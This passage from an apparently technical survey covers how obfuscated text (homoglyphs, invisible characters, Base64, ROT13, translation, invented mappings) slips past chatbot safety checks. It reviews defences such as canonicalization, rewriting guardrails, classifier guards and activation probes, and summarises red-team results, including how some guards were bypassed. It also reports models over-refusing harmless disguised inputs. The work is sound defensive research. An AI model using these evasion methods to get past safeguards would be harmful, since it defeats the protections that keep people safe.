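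AWS recommends a blunter method for model input, deleting these invisible letters or blocking messages that contain them. Deletion turns the three flags into plain black ones, which AWS considers a minor drawback for most businesses. That seems right, since these letters have few other uses. Deleting all invisible characters would be much worse, as the Persian example shows.

None of these measures alerts the model itself. The model receives code points, so an empty box on a screen would not help it. A developer would have to add words to the input, such as a note that a certain word contains a Cyrillic letter. Nobody seems to have published a deployed system that does this, and it could backfire. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a sentence announcing an encoding was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse most harmless requests in ordinary English. A more specific note might work better,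 but a developer would need to measure the harm gap with and without it.

A system could also send marked text to a human reviewer. Adjei and Ayivor propose this for doubtful emails, including very short ones that mention payments, but warn that an organization with more than 100,000 emails a day may have to send fewer for review. A chatbot's users expect an answer within seconds, so human review is more realistic for documents and code than for conversation.

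### Ciphers, encodings and translations

The most useful domain-name rules for catching look-alike letters are the refined check on each word and the comparison of skeletons with a fixed list. For invisible characters, the most useful rule is the one that checks whether each character serves a purpose where it appears. A strict limit on permitted characters suits narrow fields, such as usernames or order numbers, but not chat.

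These rules don't catch other kinds of obfuscated text. The next table applies two of the rules to several forms of "capital". It assumes that the system accepts all characters, as a chatbot normally would.

| Form | Text | Strictest level it meets | Same skeleton as "capital"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | capital | ASCII-Only | yes |
| Look-alike | cаpital | Minimally Restrictive | yes |
| Mathematical bold | 𝐜𝐚𝐩𝐢𝐭𝐚𝐥 | Single Script | yes |
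| ROT13 | pncvgny | ASCII-Only | no |
| Base64 | Y2FwaXRhbA== | ASCII-Only | no |
| Russian | столица | Single Script | no |

The bold letters pass the script check because Unicode treats them as symbols common to all scripts. Domain names cannot contain them, so the check did not need to handle them there. Comparing skeletons still detects them because they resemble ordinary letters.

The ROT13 and Base64 versions meet the strictest level because they consist only of basic characters. Their skeletons don't match those of the original text, since "pncvgny" doesn't look like "capital". The rules for domain names detect characters that could pass for others, but every character in a cipher or an encoding is what it appears to be. A larger map would not help, because a Latin p resembles a Cyrillic р wherever it appears but stands for c only in ROT13 or another cipher with the same substitution.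 In Base64, the same letter can contribute to different parts of different words.

A filter could look for strings that resemble Base64 or words that are not in a dictionary, but that would be a different kind of rule, and it would also flag product codes and error logs. Translation is even harder to detect, because a request translated into Yoruba to avoid a refusal can be identical to what a Yoruba speaker would have typed.

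## Canonicalization before the safety check

A developer can convert every input to a standard form and run the safety check on the result, instead of looking for suspicious characters. Security engineers call this conversion canonicalization. It can handle Base64 and translations, which the rules for domain names miss, if the developer can reverse them.

### Four ways to standardize text

Canonicalization is a function C that converts an input x to a standard form, C(x). Ideally, two inputs would have the same standard form exactly when they have the same content. Real functions fall short of this. They may give two versions of the same content different standard forms, so that obfuscation survives, or give texts with different meanings the same standard form, which damages ordinary input.

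Developers have four main methods, which they can combine:

- Unicode normalization replaces variants of a character with one standard version.
- Removing invisible characters deletes some or all of the characters that a reader can't see.
- Decoding known formats turns Base64, hexadecimal and similar encodings back into text.
- Rewriting by a model has a language model restate the input in plain English.

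The mildest form of Unicode normalization merges only characters that should always look and behave the same, such as the two ways of storing ç. A stronger form, NFKC, also merges characters that may look different but that Unicode treats as variants of the same letter or symbol. NFKC breaks each character into its standard parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and then recombines letters with their accents. The table shows its effect on four versions of "Paris".

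| Version | Text | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | Ｐａｒｉｓ | Paris |
| Mathematical bold | 𝐏𝐚𝐫𝐢𝐬 | Paris |
| Cyrillic а | Pаris | Pаris (still with the Cyrillic а) |
| Base64 | UGFyaXM= | UGFyaXM= |

Full-width letters, which match the width of Chinese characters, and mathematical bold letters count as variants of ordinary letters, but the Cyrillic а is a separate letter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) explains that no form of normalization changes ASCII characters, so Base64 text stays the same.

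NFKC also merges characters that differ in meaning. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and it removes the bold type that distinguishes a vector from a number in some formulas. The Unicode Consortium therefore warns developers not to apply NFKC "blindly" to arbitrary text, and likens it to converting text to lowercase, which is useful for some comparisons but not always appropriate.

The hard part of decoding is finding the encoded text. Base64 uses ordinary letters, so any four-letter English word is also a valid Base64 string, although it usually decodes to gibberish. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) decodes a text only if it is long enough, consists mostly of Base64 characters and decodes without an error. It leaves every other format unchanged. The filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) looks for Base64 strings inside longer prompts, decodes them, and adds the label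 "DECODED" before a classifier checks the text. Legitimate prompts can contain similar patterns, so the filter doesn't block a prompt just for containing one.

Simple canonicalization can make a classifier much less sensitive to obfuscation. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a classifier that flags five kinds of harmful text in Polish. They added a step that replaces look-alike characters, closes up spaced-out words and turns digits back into the letters they stand for. Without this step, look-alikes changed 5.5% of the classifier's verdicts and inserted spaces changed 10%. With it, the figures fell to zero and 2.4%. The classifier had already seen such alterations in training, so the step added robustness that training had not provided.

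Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing Polish accents. "Sad" means orchard and "sąd" means court, but when a writer leaves out accents, "sad" could be either word. A program that always picked one would sometimes change the meaning.

According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, a 2025 system called DecipherGuard fixed much of guard models' weakness on encoded prompts by decoding each prompt before classifying it.

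### Checking before decoding

Canonicalization protects a system only if it happens before the check. Web developers learned this long before language models existed, and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the mistake of checking first as *CWE-180*.

In the entry's example, a program should open files only in a folder called "safe_dir". It checks that the requested path begins with "/safe_dir/" and then converts the path to its standard form. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the check, but two dots mean "go up one folder", so its standard form is "/", the top folder of the system. The program would catch this if it converted the path before checking it.

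A check can also come too early when a program decodes its input twice. Web addresses write a space as "%20" and a percent sign as "%25", so a file name can carry two layers of encoding:

| Stage | File name |
|---|---|
| As sent | my%2520notes |
| After one decoding | my%20notes |
| After two decodings | my notes |

In 2001, Microsoft's web server IIS decoded file names, checked them for forbidden paths, and then decoded them again. The second decoding was unnecessary, but it could produce a path that had not been checked. Attackers could use this to reach files outside the website's folders and run commands on the server, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001). MITRE's *CWE-174*, the entry on double decoding, lists several later programs with the same fault.

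Microsoft released a fix, and IIS later gained a general test for double encoding. According to Tenable's *4.5 Ensure Double-Encoded requests will be rejected*, the server converts the request to its standard form twice and rejects it if the two results differ. In the notation above, it accepts x only if C(C(x)) = C(x). Microsoft's *Configure Request Filtering in IIS* (2012) lists a separate error code for requests that fail.

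A chatbot with an input filter resembles the faulty server because the filter checks the text before the model decodes it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) warns that this order lets encoded text past the filter. It gives a harmless example, a Base64 string that decodes to a German instruction to tell the user about the risks of wheat beer. A filter that looked for words about beer would find none in the encoded string. The researchers presented the string as a riddle and asked the model only to decode it. The model often did so, and sometimes did more than that.

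Developers can't remove a model's ability to read Base64 the way Microsoft could remove the second decoding, so they can't follow MITRE's rule against decoding the same input twice. The filter can only try to decode everything the model will decode.

The order of the steps within C also matters. A Base64 string in full-width letters needs normalizing before a decoder can recognize it, and the decoded text may contain more full-width letters that need normalizing too. *CASHEWS* (2026), a tool that prepares software packages for a malware check, repeats its steps until it finds nothing more to decode or reaches a limit. In one of its examples, the first round simplifies a piece of code, which exposes a Base64 string that the second round decodes.

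The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized, for instance when the first ends in a letter and the second begins with an accent. Chatbots often combine a user's message with documents and search results, so a developer should canonicalize the combined text and not only its parts.

### Rewriting the input in plain English

A decoder works only on the formats programmed into it, while a language model can restate text written in forms that nobody has listed. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) built a safeguard on this idea in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*.

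The paper first defines what it would mean for safety to carry over from one form to another. The definition pairs two sets of inputs, such as English requests and their Welsh translations, so that both members of each pair have the same meaning and are equally harmful or harmless. A system is safe for this pairing if a safe response to one member guarantees a safe response to the other. To solve the whole problem, a system would have to be safe for every reasonable pairing, including those that involve ciphers, pictures of text and requests spread over several messages.

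This definition measures only consistency. A system that refuses everything meets it, and so does one that gives harmful help with both members of every pair.

The models in the study often responded differently to the same text when the researchers split it over several messages. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% worked only as a single message.

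The safeguard, called the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, has four steps:

1. A language model restates the input as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The chatbot's model answers the restated version.
3. If that answer is a refusal, the user receives it.
4. Otherwise, the model answers the original input, and the user receives that answer.

Broomfield and colleagues chose plain English because safety training covers it well. The six models they tested on images gave harmful answers to only 1% to 10% of harmful requests written in ordinary text. The first two steps do for any model roughly what o1 did in its own reasoning with the ROT13 request.

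The researchers tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, which also did the rewriting. They used the two kinds of disguise that had worked best against that model. One split a phrase across several images. The other replaced words with unrelated ones and used background colors to show which belonged together. The table compares the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia. The last row includes only the verdicts from the first three steps.

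| System | Harmful inputs that succeeded (%) | Harmless inputs refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44 | 13 |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7 | 42 |
| With the rewriting guardrail | 6 | 17 |
| Rewriting check by itself | 14 | 6 |

The guardrail cut successful attacks from 44% to 6% and raised refusals of harmless inputs by only four points. NeMo stopped about as many attacks but refused far more harmless inputs. GPT-4o still answers the original input whenever the check lets it through, so the guardrail's reduction in successful attacks must come from additional refusals, not from garbled rewriting.

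This is good evidence that rewriting can work, but the test was narrow. It covered one model from 2024 and two disguises that rely on images, and the researchers had not designed the attacks to get past a rewriter. The guardrail also takes a lot of computation. Before answering an innocent request, the system has to rewrite it, answer the rewritten version, and judge whether that answer is a refusal.

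*Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested translation as a form of rewriting. It compared translating toxic posts into English before classifying them with classifying them directly in their original languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best direct classifier that had not trained on similar data. That comparison somewhat favors translation because there were more combinations to choose from, but translation still won in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same classifier throughout. Against direct classifiers that had trained on similar data, translation won in only 3 of 7 languages.

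Translation helped more when the language had plenty of text on the web and when the translator was better. It therefore helps least for languages such as Amharic, where models also refuse harmful requests least reliably. Some models refused to translate toxic posts, which left the classifier with nothing to classify. Further training on translation mostly fixed these refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

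### What remains of the gap

Let D again be the set of inputs that a model can decode and follow, and S the set that its safety training covers. Without canonicalization, the gap consists of the inputs that are in D but not in S. If the system checks C(x) instead of x, the gap becomes

{x ∈ D : C(x) ∉ S}

Canonicalization narrows the gap between what the model understands and what its safety training covers. What remains are inputs that the model can follow but that the canonicalizer, C, does not convert into a form the training covers. If C is NFKC alone, it converts a request in Unicode bold letters to plain text but leaves the same request in Base64 unchanged, so the Base64 version stays in the gap.

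A format that C misses matters only if the model can read it. Maddula found that leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, nearly eliminated harmful help from five open models, as Base64 had, because the models often misunderstood the requests. Those inputs were mostly outside D. But D grows as models improve, while a decoder handles new formats only after someone adds them, so a C that is adequate for one model may not be for the next. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the model it protects.

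Translating a request into plain English also doesn't guarantee that it reaches S. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 100 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the worst of several paraphrases. Choosing the worst paraphrase exaggerates the difference, but the wording clearly matters. A rewriter that preserves the meaning of a request could still produce wording that the model is less likely to refuse.

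Canonicalization can therefore open gaps as well as close them. If the model would have refused x but the rewritten version sounds milder, checking only C(x) lets the request through. The rewriting guardrail avoids this because GPT-4o can still refuse the original in the last step. An attack on it has to get past both checks, so its gap is

{x ∈ D : x ∉ S and C(x) ∉ S}

This set can never be larger than the original gap, and the published results are consistent with this limit. 44% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o alone, and the rewriting check missed 14%. If the two failed independently, about 6% (0.44 × 0.14) would get past both, which matches the measured rate. False refusals combine in the same way. GPT-4o accepted 87% of the harmless inputs and the check accepted 94%, so both should accept about 82%. The full system accepted 83%.

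Three kinds of input show where a particular C is likely to fail.

A canonicalizer that decodes only once leaves nested encodings partly encoded. The table shows "Paris" encoded twice in Base64, and in ROT13 and then Base64.

| Stage | Base64 twice | ROT13, then Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | VUdGeWFYTT0= | Q25ldmY= |
| After one round of Base64 decoding | UGFyaXM= | Cnevf |
| After two rounds | Paris | Cnevf |

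Repeating the decoding solves the first case but not the second, because the decoder doesn't handle ROT13. To add ROT13, the decoder would need some way to recognize ordinary language. The only sign that "Cnevf" is encoded is that it isn't a word, and applying ROT13 a second time turns "Paris" back into "Cnevf", so a decoder that repeated the step until nothing changed would never stop.

A developer could also borrow the test from IIS and reject any prompt that still changes in a second round. That would catch text encoded twice in Base64, but it would also reject legitimate prompts containing such text, which programmers sometimes find in configuration files. Very deep nesting is less of a concern for a model without tools, because its decoding errors build up with each layer and eventually put the text outside D. A model that can run code doesn't have this limit.

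No list can include a mapping that a user invents during the conversation. Broomfield and colleagues give a harmless example of a word-for-word mapping in which "build an interesting birdhouse" means "write an academic paper". A rewriting model can apply such a mapping if its input includes it. The color-based disguise was a mapping of this kind, and the guardrail's results suggest that GPT-4o could often work it out.

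But in that test, the whole mapping was in a single input. If the user explains the mapping in one message and uses it several messages later, a rewriter that receives only the latest message will get an ordinary sentence about a birdhouse and pass it on unchanged. The model still has the earlier message in its context and writes the paper. Because the meaning of a message can depend on something much earlier, C has to take the whole conversation as its input, which makes it slower and requires more compute.

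The birdhouse request also has two readings, because it makes sense without the mapping. C is a function, so it can return a standard form for only one of them. Ordinary words can be ambiguous in the same way. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and "terra" is Italian for earth but also "green" in ROT13. If C returns the harmless reading and the model acts on the other, the check has approved a different request from the one the model carries out.

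A system could list every plausible reading of a message and refuse if any of them is harmful. This would catch the harmful readings on the list, but it would also refuse more innocent requests. For example, a sentence about a gift would also be checked as a sentence about poison, because "Gift" means "poison" in German. Context shows which reading is meant in most messages, but a safeguard that uses context has to interpret the conversation about as well as the model does.

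A rewriting model is also a new target, because it reads text that an attacker wrote. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three small models never to write the word "purple", a rule chosen so that any violation would be unambiguous. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase each input before the model saw it. Paraphrasing stopped nearly 100% of a fixed set of attacks, but only 10% to 38% of attacks designed with the paraphraser in mind, depending on the model.

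The models in that study are old, and the researchers had full access to their internals, which attackers of a commercial chatbot don't have. Current models may be much harder to mislead while they rewrite text. Still, the results from Broomfield and colleagues are comparable to those for the fixed attacks, so their 6% could be much too low for an attacker who knows about the guardrail.

### Answering the original or the standard form

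Once C(x) has passed the check, the system can answer either x or C(x). The advantage of answering C(x) is that the model works on the same text that was checked. If C dropped a hidden instruction or chose one of two readings, the model never receives the dropped instruction or the other reading. MITRE's corrected program works the same way, because it opens the path that it has checked.

A file path loses nothing important in its standard form, but a question often does:

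| Original question | Possible standard form | What the model can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| What does UGFyaXM= decode to? | What does Paris decode to? | Decode the string |
| What is 2⁵? | What is 25? | Calculate the power |
| Is "recieve" spelled correctly? | Is "receive" spelled correctly? | Notice the mistake |
| How formal is "Könnten Sie mir helfen"? | How formal is "Could you help me"? | Judge the German |

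Canonicalization is especially likely to break computer code. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line affect what the program does, and changing a single character in a name can stop it from running. The guardrail's rewriter also has to restate the "core intent" of a request, so it may leave out the requested tone or length, or a detail that looked unimportant.

Answering x keeps all of this, but the model may then read something in x that C missed. The model also still tends to refuse unusual text. In the study by Broomfield and colleagues, one version of Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless inputs in disguised form. The guardrail can't reduce such refusals, because the model still has to answer the original.

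The last two rows of the guardrail results give a rough estimate of the tradeoff. If GPT-4o had answered the rewritten inputs, only the rewriting check would have refused any, so refusals of harmless inputs would have fallen from 17% to 6%. But up to 14% of the attacks would have succeeded instead of 6%, because there would have been no second chance to refuse them. The study did not measure how useful the answers to the rewritten inputs were.

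The better choice depends on what the system is for. A coding assistant or a translator has to answer the original, because the user is asking about the exact text. A bot that only handles delivery questions could answer the standard form and lose little, as long as the rewriter copies order numbers exactly.

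## Safeguards that can read what the model reads

A rewriting model has to understand a conversation about as well as the chatbot it protects, or it will pass on whatever it missed. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that any safeguard should understand at least as much as the model it protects, a principle they called safety-capability parity.

### The case for parity

Let D again be the set of inputs that a model can decode and follow, and let G be the set that its guard can decode. Parity requires G to contain everything in D. If the model can read Base64 and the guard cannot, a harmful request in Base64 is in D but not in G, so the guard cannot recognize it as harmful. Wei and colleagues use this example and point out that the guard would also miss a harmful answer in Base64.

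They expected the difference to grow and suggested, for example, that GPT-5 might be able to read ROT13. Attackers can also use a capable model to look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. In the 2023 study, models asked to disguise a request devised forms of writing that they could read themselves. Human reviewers can only partly help, because they may also struggle to read obfuscated text.

A guard that understands everything the model does can still fail to stop harmful requests. GPT-4 could read Base64, yet it complied with some harmful requests written in it. A guard also has to recognize the harm in what it decodes and act on it. A separate guard has an advantage here because its developers train it only to classify, and that training doesn't have to compete with training to give helpful answers.

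Parity may not always be necessary either. A guard could block any text that it cannot read, and even the one-layer model from 2023 could tell Base64 from other text. But such blanket refusal would also block harmless text from programmers and from people who write Arabic in Latin letters. It also works only if the text looks unusual. If a user had earlier given a private meaning to an ordinary sentence about a birdhouse, the guard would let it through.

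### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalized part of this argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* by proving that, for some models, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for sending a message that nobody can read until later. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a large, fixed amount of computation. The steps must be done in order, so using more computers doesn't help. A model with enough time can recover a message hidden this way, but a filter that has to finish much sooner can't. The filter also can't detect that there is a hidden message, so blocking whatever looks strange doesn't work either.

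The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The filter does much less computation than the model.
- The filter has no access to the model's internals, although its developers may have tested the model on many prompts while training the filter.
- Innocent prompts vary widely, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have plausible designs, but the security of each depends on an unproved assumption.

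Ball and colleagues consider the first assumption realistic. A filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and its developers would have to make sure the filter was trustworthy too.

This worst-case result shows that fast filtering fails for some possible models, but not that it fails for any particular chatbot. The model in the proof checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and carries out the message inside. Ball and colleagues concede that such behavior may be contrived, and a developer has no reason to build a chatbot that does this. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, more than $60 million was stolen from a program on the Ethereum network through a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show how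 likely a similar failure is in a language model.

The theorem also has little bearing on Base64 or look-alike letters. A short program decodes Base64 almost instantly, so a guard that cannot read it lacks a decoding method rather than computing time, and its developers can supply that method. Computation could matter more when a reasoning model spends thousands of steps on a difficult cipher and the filter reads the prompt only once.

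Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that may edit a prompt, as a canonicalizer does. This version assumes that text can be marked in a way that survives the permitted edits, which they acknowledge nobody can yet guarantee for every edit that preserves the meaning. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. But it uses an equally artificial definition of harm, in which an answer is harmful because it contains a hidden message that the filter cannot extract. They agree that filtering answers is easy if the harm is easy to recognize from the text.

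### Guards built from language models

The obvious way to try to match the model's understanding is to use a capable language model as the guard. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of this approach, beginning with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the guards should allow, such as high-school chemistry, or block, such as advice on obtaining restricted chemicals.

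A language model writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and train two guards on the results. One guard checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer token by token as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway. Because disguised examples take little effort to produce, the method can cover far more forms of writing than people could by hand.

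The guards in the first version closely matched the model they protected, since all were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could get past the guards, a form of red-teaming. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their submissions got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its strong result was partly due to indiscriminate refusal.

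A later version used guards made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to protect a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet from requests about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods missing from the guards' training data. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them, while the model alone blocked 14%. The guards raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

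A failure to understand the text probably doesn't explain that result, because the researchers had removed every attempt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The attempts used several kinds of attack, including ciphers and translations, so the overall figure doesn't show how well the guards handled ciphers alone.

On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training but no guards. A prompt guard lowered this to 2%, and adding an answer guard lowered it to 0.5%. An answer guard is especially useful against obfuscated text because the model has already decoded the request. If the model answers in plain English, the guard can detect the harm even if it can't decode the request.

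This advantage disappears if the answer is disguised as well as the prompt, as in the most effective Base64 condition of the 2023 experiment. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the prompt guard to block attempts to set up a code or to make the answer unreadable without the prompt. This closes a gap, but it also means that some prompts are refused for their disguise alone.

Their tests of guard size are the most direct evidence for parity. They trained guards of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. Among prompt guards, larger ones also lost less accuracy on attacks unlike those in training. But training on more data and more kinds of disguise generally helped too, so a smaller guard may be able to make up some of the difference.

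### Checking the prompt and answer together

The answer guard judged each answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed weaknesses in these production guards related to what each could read and interpret. Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single guard that reads the answer together with the prompt. Coded language is easier to recognize beside the prompt that introduced it, and the purpose of some prompts becomes clear only once the model begins to answer.

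The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the pair, so the researchers added a first stage that needs less. It checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive guard. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations.

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the separate guards. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

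| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses | Red-team attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The savings are large, although some come from newer guard models and more efficient software. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testing found few serious weaknesses. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate guards, a result at least this favorable to it would come up about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, which would happen by chance only 4% to 5% of the time. But the systems protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during testing.

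In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts, no participant found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the reward program found such attacks on the two-stage system that lacked a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a December 2025 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system recorded its verdicts alongside normal service. The rate covers all traffic, so it could hide poor performance on encoded text. If one request in a thousand contained an encoded string and the system wrongly refused half of those, these refusals would account for the entire 0.05%. Only measuring the harm gap on encoded requests could rule this out.

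These guards are less capable overall than some of the models they protect. In the two-stage test, for example, a guard made from Claude Haiku 4.5 protected Claude Opus 4. A guard may therefore need to match the model only at reading text and recognizing harm, not at writing programs or solving scientific problems. A small model may be enough for common encodings, since Claude Haiku 4.5 can read nearly all short Base64 messages. A cipher that takes long reasoning to solve would be a harder test.

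Disguising text can also make the protected model less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in two of the disguised formats that attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one format and to 49% in the other. This loss of accuracy offers some protection against disguises that make the model much less accurate, but the difference between the two formats suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

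### Probes on the model's own activations

In a two-stage system, a request that the first stage cannot read may never reach the second. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar system that begins with a fast classifier for topics such as biology. If obfuscation hid the topic from that classifier, the better second stage would not check the request.

A probe largely avoids this problem because it uses the model's own reading of the text. At each token, it takes the model's activations h and calculates a score

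z = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from labelled examples. The probe does no decoding. If the model converts an encoded request into activations like those for the plain version, the same weights give a similar score. When the model learns to read a new cipher, the probe can benefit without any change to w or b. The theorem by Ball and colleagues does not apply to it, because the theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals.

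Probes also take very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In their tests on past attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a guard made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

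The cipher experiment in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* supports the idea that a probe inherits the model's understanding. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B each of the five ciphers, using ordinary conversations and examples that explained the rule. Before and after this teaching, they tested probes that had been trained on plain text. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for the paper's proposed probe. Guessing would score 50, and the probe scored 99.9 on plain text.

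| Cipher | Before the model learned it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A number for each character | 61.3 | 98.0 |
| Reordered letters | 62.0 | 98.8 |
| Grid coordinates | 61.5 | 97.1 |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 64.2 | 98.9 |
| Random letter substitution | 61.5 | 98.7 |

The other types of probe tested improved by similar amounts. The probes stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the change in the model. This is strong evidence that a probe can work on a new cipher once the model understands it. Scores before training were a little above chance, but that may reflect cues such as length rather than partial understanding.

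A probe with an AUC near 99% can still raise too many false alarms for everyday use. In the paper's biology tests on plain text, the same kind of probe averaged an AUC of 98.2% on Llama, but only 82.2% when the measure was limited to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range closest to what a developer would accept. The researchers report only the usual AUC for the cipher results. They also found that probes perform poorly on harmless conversations full of alarming terms, such as requests for advice on a video game about spreading a disease.

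### Where a probe can fall short

The results on human languages are mixed. In the same study, a probe trained only on English scored 99.7% on other languages, about the same as one trained on many. But in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), probes scored near chance on requests that switch between languages, and retraining them on ten languages changed the average AUC by less than 0.01. Methods that used the text of the request and the response scored about 0.22 higher on average.

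Li and colleagues used different probes, and each condition had only 200 requests, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But if another method can find the harm in the text and the probe cannot, access to the activations is evidently not enough to detect it. The model may not have represented the harm clearly, or the probe may have learned the wrong pattern.

A second objection is that the signal may not appear until a late layer, as happened in Frank's cipher experiment with Phi-4-mini. This matters less for a probe, which can read any layer and doesn't have to pass information back to an earlier one. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system reads every layer, and versions that read fewer did worse.

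Late detection is a bigger problem if the model works out the meaning only while it writes. The probe then has to keep scoring the answer, and the user may receive part of it before the score is high enough to stop the rest. Even a short delay can matter. During the red-teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged an answer. One report seemed to have defeated the whole system, but Sharma and colleagues traced its success to this error. A developer could hold back the first part of each answer until the probe has scored it, but users would have to wait longer.

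Some probes predict whether a request is harmful, and others predict whether the model's answer will be unsafe. In one example from Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for a graphic description of violence. A probe for harmful requests correctly scored the request 0.998, while a probe for unsafe answers correctly scored it 0.069. A probe for unsafe answers could also distinguish the harmful requests that Llama would refuse from those it would answer, with an AUC of 0.973. A developer could use both kinds of probe to focus on requests that are harmful and likely to get an unsafe answer. But probes for unsafe answers would need separate testing on encoded text, because the success of harmful-request probes there doesn't show that they would work too.

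Attackers may also learn to evade a probe. Li and colleagues altered activations directly and reversed the probe's rankings in all ten configurations they tested. A chatbot's users cannot do that, since they control only the text. *Segment-Level Coherence* acknowledges that it did not fully test attackers who adapt their text to the probe. The red-teaming of Anthropic's final system was a partial test of this, because participants had to get past both a probe and a guard, but it doesn't show how well the probe would have done alone.

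### Reasoning about the decoded request

The protected model can also act as its own safeguard, which guarantees that the safeguard can read whatever the model can. This works only if the model applies its safety training to what it decodes. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, announced in December 2024 with the o1 models, trains a model to do this in its written reasoning.

The procedure has four stages:

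1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives prompts along with the relevant safety policies and writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then removes the policies from the prompts, leaving examples in which the reasoning refers to policies that the prompt doesn't contain.
3. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the policies and reason about them.
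4. In reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the policies scores the answers, and the first model learns to reason in ways that earn higher scores.

Older methods used written policies to label answers as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. Teaching the model the rules directly could help with obfuscated text, because a rule against helping someone evade the police applies equally to a request in ROT13. Once the model has written the request out in plain English, it can compare the request with the rule.

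OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, but its announcement gives no figures for encoded or non-English requests. The announcement also doesn't establish whether the training data included encoded requests, so o1's refusal of the ROT13 request doesn't show that safety training carries over to an encoding it never covered.

Other researchers have since applied the idea to open models. Wang, Tu and colleagues built *STAR-1*, a set of about 1,000 training examples with reasoning based on safety policies, for models such as DeepSeek-R1. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from seven stronger ones. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers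 sampled eight answers per harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced a safe one more than half the time.

The trained model's activations for the unsafe answers were also closer to those of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang chose the answer whose activations had moved furthest from the original model's, which reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three standard tests. Accuracy fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test.

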